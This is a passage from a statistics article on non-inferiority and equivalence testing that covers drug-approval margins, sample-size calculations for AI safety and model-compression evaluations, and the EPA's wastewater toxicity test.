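M1 comes mostly from data, while M2 depends on a judgement about how much loss of benefit is acceptable for patients. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, drug companies complained that the FDA's 2010 draft defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", but the final version contained no new definition. EFSPI, a federation of European pharmaceutical statisticians, argued in comments on the draft that meeting M1 should be enough. A company in a placebo-controlled trial has to show only that its drug has an effect above zero, and EFSPI saw no reason to require more of a company that used an active control.

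The FDA replies that the two situations differ. Trials use an active control because withholding its benefit would be unethical, so it would make little sense to approve a drug that loses most of that benefit. The agency cites a 1995 White House statement that a new therapy should be as effective as approved alternatives when the disease is life-threatening, can cause irreversible harm or is seriously contagious. This is a good reason to have a clinical margin, but it does not show that 50% is the right share of the benefit to preserve. The European draft adds that preserving a percentage does not in itself justify a margin clinically, because losing a large part of a very large benefit may be unacceptable.

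The FDA applies M1 strictly and M2 with some flexibility. It might accept a trial that showed 48% preservation when the target was 50%. It also allows a wider M2 for a drug with other advantages, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency would not let a company widen the margin in advance because of advantages it has only assumed. The company would have to demonstrate them in the trial, and regulators would weigh them against any loss of benefit.

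The European draft would replace guidance from 2000 and 2005. Public consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and in August the European Medicines Agency still listed it as a draft. The FDA listed its 2016 guidance as final in March 2026. Under the European draft, researchers should also follow broader documents that cover the subject from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries: E9 on statistical principles, E9(R1) on defining what a trial estimates, and E10 on choosing a control group.

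### Whether the old benefit still holds

The derivation works only if the control is as effective in the new trial as it was in the old ones. Regulators call this the constancy assumption. Researchers cannot check it directly in a trial without a placebo group.

Suppose a control cured 40% of patients in an earlier trial and a placebo cured 30%, so M1 is 10 percentage points and M2, set at half of M1, is 5. If the control's true advantage over placebo in the new trial is 8 points, ruling out a 5-point loss still shows that the new drug has some effect, but not that it preserves half of the control's effect. If the advantage has fallen to 4 points, a drug with no effect is only 4 points worse than the control and could pass the non-inferiority test.

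Advances in medicine can reduce an old drug's benefit. ACE inhibitors lowered deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to diuretics and often digoxin. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and the FDA notes that nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors add as much benefit to this combination.

Trialists can make the new trial resemble the old ones in its patients, doses and outcome measures, and they can shrink the margin. The European Medicines Agency treats the preserved share partly as a safeguard against violations of constancy, and wants it to be clearly above zero even when the only aim is to show that a drug works.

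How analysts combine the old and new data also affects the protection. In the four-step procedure, they in effect add the standard error from the old trials to the one from the new trial. The alternative "synthesis" method treats all the data as one body of evidence and takes the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which is always smaller. With errors of 1.53 and 3.06, the four-step procedure gives 4.59 and the synthesis method gives 3.42. The synthesis method is more efficient if constancy holds but has no built-in allowance for constancy failing. The FDA recommends the four-step procedure for M1 and accepts the synthesis method for M2.

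Constancy matters less when testing whether a new thing is more harmful than an old one, because the trial measures both. But the result is useful only if the old one's level of harm is still acceptable. For example, evaluators might have judged an AI model safe when it could only answer questions. If users can now connect either that model or a new one to tools that let it act on its answers, showing that the new model is no more capable would be weak evidence that it is safe.

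### Differences and ratios

A margin can be a difference, such as "no more than 5 points worse", or a ratio, such as "no more than 1.33 times the risk". The two diverge when the baseline rate changes. The FDA illustrates this with four hypothetical studies in which the control always cuts the failure rate by a quarter:

| Study | Failure rate on control | Failure rate on placebo | Difference | Ratio, control to placebo |
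|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 5 points | 0.75 |
| 2 | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 0.75 |
| 3 | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 0.75 |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0.75 |

If trialists took a 20-point margin from study 4 and ran a new trial in patients like those in study 1, a placebo would be only 5 points worse than the control and would pass if the trial were large enough. A ratio margin of 1 / 0.75, or 1.33, adjusts to the new baseline. It would set the limit at 1.33 times the control rate of 15%, or 20%, which is the placebo rate.

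This happened with clot-dissolving drugs. Placebo-group mortality in the streptokinase trials was falling over time, so the 2.1-point benefit behind the reteplase margin would no longer have held. The FDA switched to ratios for later drugs. For tenecteplase, it concluded that alteplase, the comparator, reduced mortality to at most 0.78 of the placebo rate. To preserve half of that reduction, tenecteplase's mortality could be at most 0.89 of the placebo rate, or 0.89 / 0.78 = 1.14 times the alteplase rate. The upper confidence bound on the ratio to alteplase in the trial was 1.104, and the FDA approved the drug.

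The choice between a difference margin and a ratio margin also arises for harms. If the comparator causes harm in 1% of uses, a difference margin of 2 points would let the rate triple, while a ratio margin of 1.33 would let it rise only to 1.33%. At a baseline of 60%, however, the ratio margin would permit a rise to 80%, or 200,000 extra harms per million uses. Ratios tend to be more stable across populations, but differences show how many more people are harmed. A tester who cares about both can set both margins and require the new product to meet the stricter one. A ratio margin is unusable when the comparator's rate is zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

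### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

This reasoning is unconvincing if researchers choose the margin after they know the result. They are most tempted to do so when a trial has failed to show that a new drug is better and the company wants to claim that it is at least not worse. The FDA does not accept a non-inferiority claim if researchers set the margin after the results were known. The European Medicines Agency says that switching a trial's objective from superiority to non-inferiority after it has started is rarely acceptable, in part because a trial designed to show superiority may have the wrong comparator.

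The European draft is also stricter about narrowing a margin afterwards than the earlier European advice that Campbell and Gustafson discuss. The draft permits narrowing only if researchers planned it in advance and controlled the overall error rate.

Fixing the margin before the new trial does not fully solve the problem, because researchers already know the results of the old trials they derive it from. They could leave out an old trial in which the control did badly to get a larger M1. In the aspirin example, the largest of the six trials found slightly more deaths on aspirin than on placebo. The FDA says that excluding that trial for this reason would be invalid. It also forbids searching through outcome measures for the one on which the control looked best.

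### Drift through repeated comparisons

A margin limits the loss in one comparison, but small losses can add up if each new version becomes the comparator for the next. Drug researchers call this "biocreep".

Suppose an AI model succeeds at 10% of hazardous tasks, and the rule allows each update to raise that rate by up to 2 percentage points over the previous version. After five updates the rate could approach 20%. In the earlier 20-task test, 10% was harmless and 20% was dangerous, so a harmless model could become dangerous without any update breaking the rule.

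Ten points is the most the rule permits, but a loss that large is unlikely because an update that is exactly 2 points worse passes only 2.5% of the time. Smaller losses are a more realistic risk. If each update is 1 point worse and the tests are large enough to pass such an update 90% of the time, all five will pass in 59% of cases (0.9^5), and the last version will be 5 points worse than the first.

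Flaws in the trials speed up the drift. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of falsely claiming non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, because switching makes the groups more alike. An inferior treatment that passes this way can then become the comparator for the next trial.

The usual remedy is to keep the original comparator. In the example with 1-point losses, the second update would be 2 points worse than the original and would pass only 2.5% of the time. When the original is no longer available for new trials, researchers can base the margin on the early evidence for it, as *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs. They can also test all the candidates in a single trial. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this to find the shortest effective course of treatment, rather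 than the usual approach of shortening the course step by step.

With a fixed comparator, patients in a new trial may have to receive an outdated drug, and old placebo trials become less reliable evidence of that drug's effect as medicine changes. Software developers can avoid the first problem by storing the original version. But a fixed comparator also allows later improvements to be lost. If a model's success rate at hazardous tasks falls from 10% to 4% over several updates, the next version could return to 10% and still be no worse than the original.

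Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined this choice for medical software that its maker keeps updating. One simple policy compares each update with the version first approved, and another compares it with the most recently approved version. They note that the second encourages improvement over time. Neither policy limits the errors that build up over many tests, and drift was frequent under simple policies in their simulations. A fixed comparator alone cannot prevent errors from accumulating. If a company submits 20 unacceptable updates and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

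Feng and colleagues therefore designed policies that limit errors across the whole series of tests, for example by capping the expected number of bad approvals. In the simulations, these policies controlled drift and rejected few additional beneficial updates. But the simulations assumed that the patients and data stayed the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such guarantees fail when the data change, and studies policies for that case.

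A regulator could also require each update to pass non-inferiority tests against both the original and the best version so far. This would limit total drift and protect progress, but good updates would fail more often. An update with a 90% chance of passing each test might have only an 80% chance of passing both, and the developer would need more data to raise that to 90%.

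## How each presumption changes the sample size

The required sample size depends mostly on how far the true effect is from the value in the null hypothesis. Reversing the null hypothesis does not by itself increase the sample size much. Clearing a product takes a larger sample when its true effect is close to the margin than when it is well inside, just as detecting a small hazard takes a larger sample than detecting a large one.

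### Tasks for one model

In the 20-task test, a success rate of 10% was harmless, a rate of 20% was dangerous, and most scores were inconclusive. Evaluators can estimate how many tasks would separate the two rates by approximating the binomial distribution with a normal curve.

Each result is a success or a failure, so its standard deviation is s = √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true success rate. This is 0.3 when p is 10% and 0.4 when p is 20%. Over n tasks, the observed rate has a standard error of s/√n.

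Suppose the evaluators presume safety and want a 5% significance level and 80% power:

1. To keep false alarms at 5%, they call the model dangerous only if its observed rate is above 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.3/√n.
2. To catch a dangerous model 80% of the time, they need this cut-off to be 0.842 standard errors below 20%, at 0.20 − 0.842 × 0.4/√n.
3. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / 0.10]², which rounds up to 69 tasks.

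The general formula is:

n = [(z_α × s_null + z_β × s_true) / (p_true − p_null)]²

Here p_null is the rate at the edge of the null hypothesis, p_true is the rate at which the evaluators want the stated power, and s_null and s_true are the matching standard deviations. The value of z_α is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power and 1.645 for 95% power.

The same formula covers both presumptions:

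| Presumption | Evaluators want to show that the rate is | True rate | Power | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Above 10% | 20% | 95% | 133 |
| Danger | Below 20% | 10% | 95% | 133 |
| Safety | Above 10% | 20% | 80% | 69 |
| Danger | Below 20% | 10% | 80% | 83 |
| Safety | Above 10% | 15% | 80% | 253 |
| Danger | Below 20% | 15% | 80% | 368 |

When evaluators limit both error rates to 5%, they need the same number of tasks under either presumption. The decision rule is also nearly the same, with a cut-off at about 19 successes out of 133 tasks, so the choice of null hypothesis hardly affects any verdict.

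With 80% power, the presumption of danger needs 14 more tasks than the opposite presumption. The stricter error limit applies to the null hypothesis, which under the presumption of danger is the 20% rate, and results are noisier at 20% than at 10%. If the harmless rate were 80% and the dangerous rate 90%, results would be noisier at the harmless rate, and the presumption of danger would need fewer tasks.

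The last two rows show a much larger effect on sample size. A model with a true rate of 15% is below the dangerous level, but proving this takes 368 tasks, over four times as many as for a model with a rate of 10%. Under the presumption of safety, detecting that the same model is above 10% takes 253 tasks, nearly four times as many as for a model with a rate of 20%.

The formula uses a normal approximation, but successes are whole numbers. An exact binomial calculation for 69 tasks gives a cut-off of 12 successes, a false alarm rate of 4.0% and a power of 75%. For 83 tasks, evaluators can clear a model with up to 10 successes, which gives a false clearance rate of 4.1% and a power of 79%. The formula is therefore good enough for planning, but evaluators should check the final design with an exact calculation.

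### Two groups of people

An uplift trial compares people who use an AI model with people who use other resources. Uplift is the increase in people's success at a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for it, when they have the model.

Both groups add noise in such a trial. If the success rates are p_C without the model and p_T with it, and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is √[(p_C(1 − p_C) + p_T(1 − p_T)) / n]. Following the same steps as before gives:

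n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_C(1 − p_C) + p_T(1 − p_T)] / D²

D is the distance between the true uplift and the value in the null hypothesis. That value is zero under the presumption of safety and the margin under the presumption of danger. *Practical approaches to Bayesian sample size determination in non-inferiority trials* gives the same formula as the standard non-Bayesian method.

The table below assumes a 10% success rate without the model, a one-sided 5% significance level, 80% power, equal-sized groups, independent participants and no dropouts. Uplift is measured in percentage points.

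| Presumption | Purpose of the trial | True uplift | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Detect a rise | 10 | 155 |
| Danger | Rule out a rise of 10 | 0 | 112 |
| Safety | Detect a rise | 5 | 538 |
| Danger | Rule out a rise of 10 | 5 | 538 |
| Danger | Rule out a rise of 10 | 8 | 3,673 |
| Danger | Rule out a rise of 5 | 0 | 446 |
| Danger | Rule out a rise of 5 | −2 | 207 |

Ruling out a 10-point rise takes 112 people per group, while detecting one takes 155. Ruling it out takes fewer because a harmless model leaves both groups at a 10% success rate, where results vary less than at 20%. If the true uplift is 5 points, halfway between zero and the margin, both presumptions need 538 people per group.

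Halving the margin from 10 points to 5 quadruples the number of people needed, from 112 to 446, because the sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the true uplift and the margin. As the true uplift approaches the margin, the number grows without limit. A model with 8 points of uplift counts as acceptable under a 10-point margin, but a developer would need over 7,000 people in total to have an 80% chance of showing that it is.

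Planners therefore take a risk when they assume zero uplift. If they recruit 112 people per group and the true uplift is 5 points, the chance of ruling out a 10-point rise falls from 80% to about 30%. But *Through the looking glass* notes that a non-inferiority trial can be considerably smaller if the new treatment is slightly better than the old one. In the last row of the table, testing a model that reduces success by 2 points takes less than half as many people as testing one with no effect.

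*Superiority and non-inferiority* reports that, for continuous outcomes, an ordinary drug trial and a non-inferiority trial have identical sample-size formulas if the effect that the first looks for equals the margin of the second. For yes-or-no outcomes, the required sizes differ slightly, and either trial may be the larger. The article argues that the effect and the margin should both be the smallest clinically important difference, so reversing the null is no good reason to change the size of the trial. In practice, reversed tests become large when testers choose a margin much smaller than the effect they would otherwise have looked for.

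Other formulas give slightly different sample sizes. *artbin*, a sample-size program from a clinical trials unit at University College London, calculates 457 people per group for a trial equivalent to the 446-person row, because it uses a different test. Changing the error limits has a larger effect. Using the 2.5% significance level that drug regulators usually require would increase 446 to 566, and keeping the 5% level but raising the power to 95% would increase it to 780.

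### Events that should almost never happen

Some harms are unacceptable even at a rate of 1%, and a test might not produce any. The normal curve is a poor approximation here, but the exact calculation is simple. If each trial causes harm with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. If the tester presumes danger, the null hypothesis is that the rate of harm is at least p. A test with no harms rejects this null at the 5% level if (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05.

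Solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is close to 3/p for small p because ln(0.05) is −2.996. Conversely, if n trials produce no events, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Bounding the rate below 1% takes 299 trials with no events, and bounding it below 0.1% takes 2,995.

The same number of patients, about 3,000, also gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a drug reaction that affects 1 person in 1,000, as Beasley and Tamura explain in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*. If nothing else can cause the event, a single case proves the hazard, so proving hazard and proving safety again take the same amount of data when the error limits are equal.

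A rule that allows no events is hard on systems that are safe but not perfect. A system with a true rate of 0.1% is ten times better than the 1% limit, yet it fails 26% of the time because at least one event turns up in 299 trials. Testers can reduce these false alarms by running more trials and allowing an event or two:

| Events allowed | Trials needed to rule out 1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.2% |
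|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 55% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 76% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 87% |

In every row, a system with a 1% event rate has just under a 5% chance of being falsely cleared. Allowing one event instead of none requires 58% more trials and cuts the false alarm rate for the system with a 0.1% event rate from 26% to 8%.

The tester has to choose the row in advance. If a developer runs 299 trials, sees one event and then adds 174 more in the hope of passing under the second row, a system with a 1% rate has two chances to pass and passes 7.6% of the time.

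Beasley and Tamura also give figures that seem to show that proving safety takes far more patients than proving harm. Detecting a reaction that affects 1 in 1,000 patients on a drug, and nobody off it, takes 7,905 patients per group with 80% power. Showing that a drug does not cause an event takes 228,049 per group, almost 29 times as many.

But the two figures are for different tasks. In the second calculation, 1 in 1,000 patients would have the event without the drug, and the trial must rule out a 30% increase, or 3 extra cases per 10,000 patients. Detecting a 30% increase from that baseline would also take about 200,000 patients per group by the two-group formula. Beasley and Tamura calculate that detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6% takes 87,851 per group. The samples in these examples are large because the background rate is low and the difference is small.

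### Existing test suites

In July 2026, Kaur applied calculations like these to eight suites of test prompts for AI models. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the mathematics is elementary and readers can check the main figures against the formulas above.

The first calculation compared two models. If the old model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%, detecting the improvement with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level takes 3,679 prompts per model. A test using the largest of the eight suites, which has 2,100 prompts, would detect the improvement 59% of the time, and one using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect it 23% of the time.

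Kaur's other main calculation was for the chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful output at all, which is a false clearance if that rate is unacceptable:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | Clean prompts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
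| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, but none can rule out 0.1%. A run on AdvBench with no harmful responses puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, which rules out 1%. But AdvBench is too small to show that one model is twice as safe as another.

The number of prompts is the only input that differs between suites. Kaur assumed the harm rates and applied the same ones to every suite, including XSTest, whose 250 prompts are harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too often. The figures therefore describe what a suite of a given size could show, not how well any particular suite works. They also do not measure harm on requests unlike those in the suite. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries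 and found that the suites' prompts resembled one another over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Most of those queries were ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

A full attack campaign can be an alternative to a larger suite. Kaur considers one that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as probable with a harmless model as with a dangerous one. A fixed suite would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The campaign's success rates are hypothetical, and it would provide no evidence if it succeeded equally often against harmless and dangerous models.

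### Items that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so ten such prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

The usual correction for correlated results multiplies the sample size by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of items in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. For families of 10 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 133 tasks in the first table become 253. For families of 25 with the same correlation, it is 3.4. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* applies the same factor to equivalence trials in which researchers assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment, so the factor does not depend on which hypothesis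 is the null.

For zero-event tests, Kaur warns that the design effect is only a rough guide and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies across families. Under that model, with the same families of 10 and correlation of 0.1, a system with a 1% harm rate would produce a clean result on 300 prompts about 12% of the time, instead of 5%. Restoring the 5% limit in this case would take 430 prompts, fewer than the 568 obtained by multiplying 299 by the design effect.

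Evaluators who ignore correlation underestimate their standard errors, so they reject the null hypothesis too often. This produces extra false alarms if the null is safety and extra false clearances if the null is danger.

The correct unit to count is not always obvious. Kaur describes a disclosure in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. The published numbers therefore support a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.1% for the share of prompts that can draw a harmful response, but they cannot give the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users would experience. Similarly, if an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole exchange counts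 as one trial.

### Why equivalence tests need more power at each edge

An equivalence test can fail in two ways even when the true difference is zero. By chance, the estimate may be too high to reject the upper null or too low to reject the lower one. If each failure has a 20% probability, the test fails 40% of the time and its power is 60%.

For 80% power, each failure can have a probability of at most 10%. Statisticians write the total chance of missing true equivalence as β, so each edge gets β/2. The matching value of z is 1.282 instead of 0.842, and the formula for TOST at a true difference of zero is:

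n = [(1.645 + 1.282) × s / Δ]²

Here s is the standard deviation of the difference on a single item, and Δ is the margin.

When the true difference is clearly nearer one edge, almost all failures occur at that edge, so the tester can use 0.842 again but must replace Δ with the distance to that edge. In the earlier example, where two model versions disagreed on 9.4% of items, a 2-point margin requires about 2,010 items if the true difference is zero and about 2,960 if it is 0.6 points.

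Published formulas differ on whether to use β or β/2. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a neuroscience study, uses β/2 in its equivalence test, while the article on cluster trials gives an equivalence formula with the full β. *Adapting power calculations to include a superiority margin* makes the opposite mistake in an example with two blood glucose analysers, using β/2 although it assumes a true difference of 0.2 units against a margin of 0.5. It gets 30 samples for a stated power of 80%. By the normal approximation, 22 samples would be enough, and 30 would give about 90% power.

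The choice matters for the tables in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026). Developers compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, and often claim that its accuracy is practically unchanged. Singh calculates how many items they would need to support that claim with TOST.

The tables are meant to give 80% power at a true difference of zero, but Singh's formula uses 0.842, the value for the full β. An appendix explains why the significance level takes a one-sided value but does not mention dividing β between the two edges. By the standard formula, Singh's sample sizes are about 28% too small and give about 60% power. Multiplying them by 1.385 raises the power to 80%.

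### The saving from paired items

Singh's main recommendation is unaffected by this error. When two models answer the same items, analysts should compare them item by item.

If analysts treat the two runs as unrelated samples, the variance of the difference on one item is 2p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This variance is about 0.5 for a model that gets half the items right. If they pair the runs, as in the earlier 1,000-item example, the variance is close to the share of items on which exactly one model is right. That share was 14% in a typical comparison on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Pairing therefore cuts the number of items needed by a factor of about 3.6.

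Singh measured disagreement in 1,707 published comparisons between an original model and its compressed version, each on one benchmark or one part of a benchmark. The table gives the items needed for a 2-point margin at the median rate of disagreement, with the corrected values alongside Singh's:

| Benchmark | Median disagreement | Singh's paired items | Paired items for 80% power | Unpaired items for 80% power |
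|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | About 720 | About 10,600 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 4.8% | 749 | About 1,040 | About 10,000 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | About 1,640 | About 3,700 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | About 3,000 | About 10,700 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | About 2,570 | About 10,700 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because compression changed fewer answers from right to wrong or back. Developers therefore have to measure how often this happens and can't infer the required number of items from a benchmark's difficulty. These figures are minimums, and they rise if compression really lowers accuracy. If it lowers MMLU accuracy by half a point, showing that the loss is below 2 points takes about 3,850 items.

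About 71% of the 1,707 comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. All of these would pass if the null hypothesis were "no difference" and fail if it were "a difference of at least 2 points", so the presumption alone would decide the result. This share probably overstates the problem for whole benchmarks, since most of the comparisons cover a single MMLU subject with relatively few items.

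Adding test items does not reduce every kind of noise. Some compression methods use a small random sample of text for calibration. In a separate experiment, Singh compared two such methods across five random samples, using four models and two benchmarks. Which method did better depended on the sample in five of the eight model-benchmark pairs. On MMLU, which has 14,042 items, accuracy varied more between samples than the number of items could explain. A developer who wants to make a claim about the method, rather than about one compressed model, needs to repeat the compression with different samples.

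### Sixteen claims that a compressed model is as good as the original

Singh also audited 17 published claims of equivalence from research papers, model descriptions and vendors' documents, and excluded one that did not meet rules fixed in advance. None of the remaining 16 had a margin set before the results were known. Ten used words such as "negligible" without a number, and six cited a measured result. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks behind it, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

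Five claims did not include enough information, or the right kind, to calculate a sample size. Singh supplied a 2-point margin for the other 11 and estimated their rates of disagreement from the published comparisons. Ten of the 11 evaluations were large enough. The eleventh, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 items, but Singh's formula required 2,010.

Singh treated this exception as uncertain because the required sample size fell to 1,364 items at a lower plausible rate of disagreement and rose to 4,328 at a higher one. The correct value for β raises this range to about 1,890 to 6,000 items, so the evaluation was too small to have 80% power at any rate between the two. The other ten evaluations are still large enough at the typical rate of disagreement, because Singh found that they could detect differences of half the margin or less.

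The audit does not show that any claim is false, and 16 claims cannot represent the whole field. Singh checked the classifications alone, after two language-model sessions had extracted the details. But the missing margins are easy to verify, and they matter more than sample size here, because most of the developers whose claims Singh could assess had enough data to support a 2-point margin but were not required to state one.

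### Who pays for noise

When data are noisy, a test usually fails to reject the null hypothesis. The table below applies this to an uplift trial with a 10% baseline, a 10-point margin and a 5% significance level. The dangerous model has an uplift of 10 points, and the harmless one has none.

| People per group | Dangerous model passes under the presumption of safety | Harmless model passes under the presumption of danger |
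|---|---|---|
| 50 | 59% | 51% |
| 100 | 36% | 76% |
| 200 | 12% | 95% |
| 400 | 1% | Over 99% |

Under the presumption of safety, a harmless model passes 95% of the time at every sample size, so its developer gains nothing from a larger trial. A larger trial hurts the developer of a dangerous model, because going from 50 to 200 people per group cuts the model's chance of passing from 59% to 12%. So anyone who wants better data, such as a regulator or an independent researcher, will probably have to pay for it.

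Under the presumption of danger, the developer of a harmless model has a reason to pay for a larger trial, because the same increase in sample size raises the model's chance of passing from 51% to 95%. The developer can also gain from cheaper ways to reduce noise, such as pairing items, measuring outcomes more carefully or keeping participants from dropping out. A dangerous model passes 5% of the time however large the trial is, so its developer gains nothing from extra data.

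But that developer could gain from running extra trials, just as a company can gain from submitting many unacceptable updates. The incentive to make estimates more precise therefore works as intended only if regulators count every trial, including those the developer would prefer not to report.

The incentive also applies only to reducing random noise. Poor instructions or too little time can lower everyone's scores and hide a model's uplift, which helps the developer under both presumptions. A developer will pay for precision only if approval is worth more than the trial costs, so a very strict margin may keep a harmless but unprofitable product off the market. The US Environmental Protection Agency still cited the incentive to produce better data as one reason for reversing the null hypothesis in wastewater tests.

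## What happened when regulators reversed the null

American regulators have presumed danger when testing wastewater, surveying radioactive sites and approving diabetes drugs. They chose different margins and error rates in each case, and the regulated parties responded in different ways.

### The wastewater test that presumed no toxicity

A discharge can meet the limit for every regulated chemical and still harm aquatic life, because pollutants act in combination and some have no limit yet. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore has some permit holders test the whole discharge, or effluent, on living organisms, such as water fleas or minnows. Technicians keep one group in clean water and another in effluent diluted to the strength it will have in the river. Acute tests compare survival, and chronic tests usually compare growth or reproduction as well.

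The null hypothesis in the traditional analysis was that the effluent was safe, meaning that organisms do at least as well in it as in clean water. The EPA limited the rate of false alarms to 5% but set no limit on how often toxic effluent could pass.

The EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) describes two problems this caused. When organisms in the same group varied widely, a large effect might not be significant, and a toxic effluent would pass. When they varied very little, a trivial effect could be significant and the effluent would fail, so a laboratory that did careful work put its client at greater risk of failing.

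### A null hypothesis of 75% of the control response

In June 2010 the EPA offered states an alternative, the Test of Significant Toxicity, which is a non-inferiority test with a ratio margin. Its null hypothesis is that the organisms' average response in the effluent is at most 75% of the control group's. For acute tests the figure is 80%, because the EPA considers deaths more serious than slower growth or fewer offspring.

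Suppose ten water fleas in clean water have an average of 20 offspring each, and ten in effluent have an average of 17, a 15% effect. The effluent average has to exceed 75% of 20, or 15 offspring, and it does so by 2. The test statistic is this difference divided by its standard error, √[(s² + 0.75² × s²) / 10], where s is the standard deviation within each group.

The table compares the new test with an ordinary one-sided t-test at the 5% level. The EPA allows a false clearance rate of 20% for this species, which makes the new test's critical value about 0.87.

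| Standard deviation | Old statistic (toxic above 1.73) | Old verdict | New statistic (non-toxic above 0.87) | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 offspring | 2.24 | Toxic | 1.69 | Non-toxic |
| 6 offspring | 1.12 | Non-toxic | 0.84 | Toxic |

The average effect is the same in both rows, but each test gives opposite verdicts on them.

### Error rates that differ by species

The EPA had two aims for the error rates. If the true effect is at the margin, an effluent should fail at least 75% of the time. If the true effect is 10% or less, it should fail no more than 5% of the time. (The document's executive summary misprints the second aim as declaring such an effluent non-toxic no more than 5% of the time.)

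To meet both aims, the agency simulated thousands of tests for each method, using the method's typical precision and minimum number of replicates. Replicates are separate test chambers that receive the same treatment. The EPA then chose the lowest false clearance rate that still kept false alarms to 5% at a 10% effect:

| Test method | False clearance rate at the margin |
|---|---|
| Sea urchin fertilisation, shellfish larvae, giant kelp | 5% |
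| Acute survival of fish, water fleas and shrimp | 10% |
| Shrimp survival and growth | 15% |
| Water flea survival and reproduction | 20% |
| Fish survival and growth, green algae growth | 25% |

This choice partly offsets the reversal. The null hypothesis is that the effluent is harmful, but the EPA fixed the discharger's protection first and let the river's protection vary. Where the standard test design is imprecise, the public bears part of the risk because harmful effluent is more likely to pass. Repeated testing reduces that risk, since an effluent with a steady 25% effect would pass four fish tests in a row only 0.4% of the time.

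In the water flea example, the two tests would have these error rates:

| Standard deviation | True effect | Error | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 offspring | 10% | False alarm | 42% | 5% |
| 3 offspring | 25% | False clearance | 3% | 20% |
| 6 offspring | 10% | False alarm | 18% | 34% |
| 6 offspring | 25% | False clearance | 44% | 20% |

The new test protects the river better than the old one when the data are noisy, but it is more lenient when the data are precise, even for an effluent exactly at the margin.

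### The EPA's evaluation

The EPA developed the procedure with results from more than 2,000 real tests and over a million simulated ones. Its *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Technical Document* (2010) lists 792 chronic tests on water fleas, 472 on fathead minnows and smaller numbers for other species. The real tests came from many laboratories and from both industrial and municipal dischargers.

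The agency compared the results of the old and new methods on the same tests. Among fathead minnow tests with an average effect of 10% to 15%, 98% counted as toxic under the old method and none did under the new one. When the effect was above 25%, every test counted as toxic under the new method, but some did not under the old one.

The second result, the 100% detection rate, follows from the formula and would have been the same with any data. Nobody knows the true effect in a real test, so the comparison has to use observed effects. If the observed response is below 75% of the control's, the new test statistic is negative and the effluent must fail. The simulations are better evidence about errors because the true effect is known in them.

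The EPA also advised states to choose one statistical approach in advance and use it in every permit, which stops anyone from picking the analysis that makes a discharge look cleanest. It recommended against lowering the 75% figure to 70%, because that would accept more harm. It told states with fewer than four valid tests to keep the older approach when deciding whether a discharge might break water quality standards. Unlike the new approach, the older one adds a safety factor for small data sets.

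### False failures and extra replicates

Dischargers objected that harmless effluents would fail, which has some merit when tests are noisy. With a standard deviation of 6 offspring and ten water fleas per group, an effluent with no effect at all would fail the new test about 11% of the time, compared with 5% for the old test.

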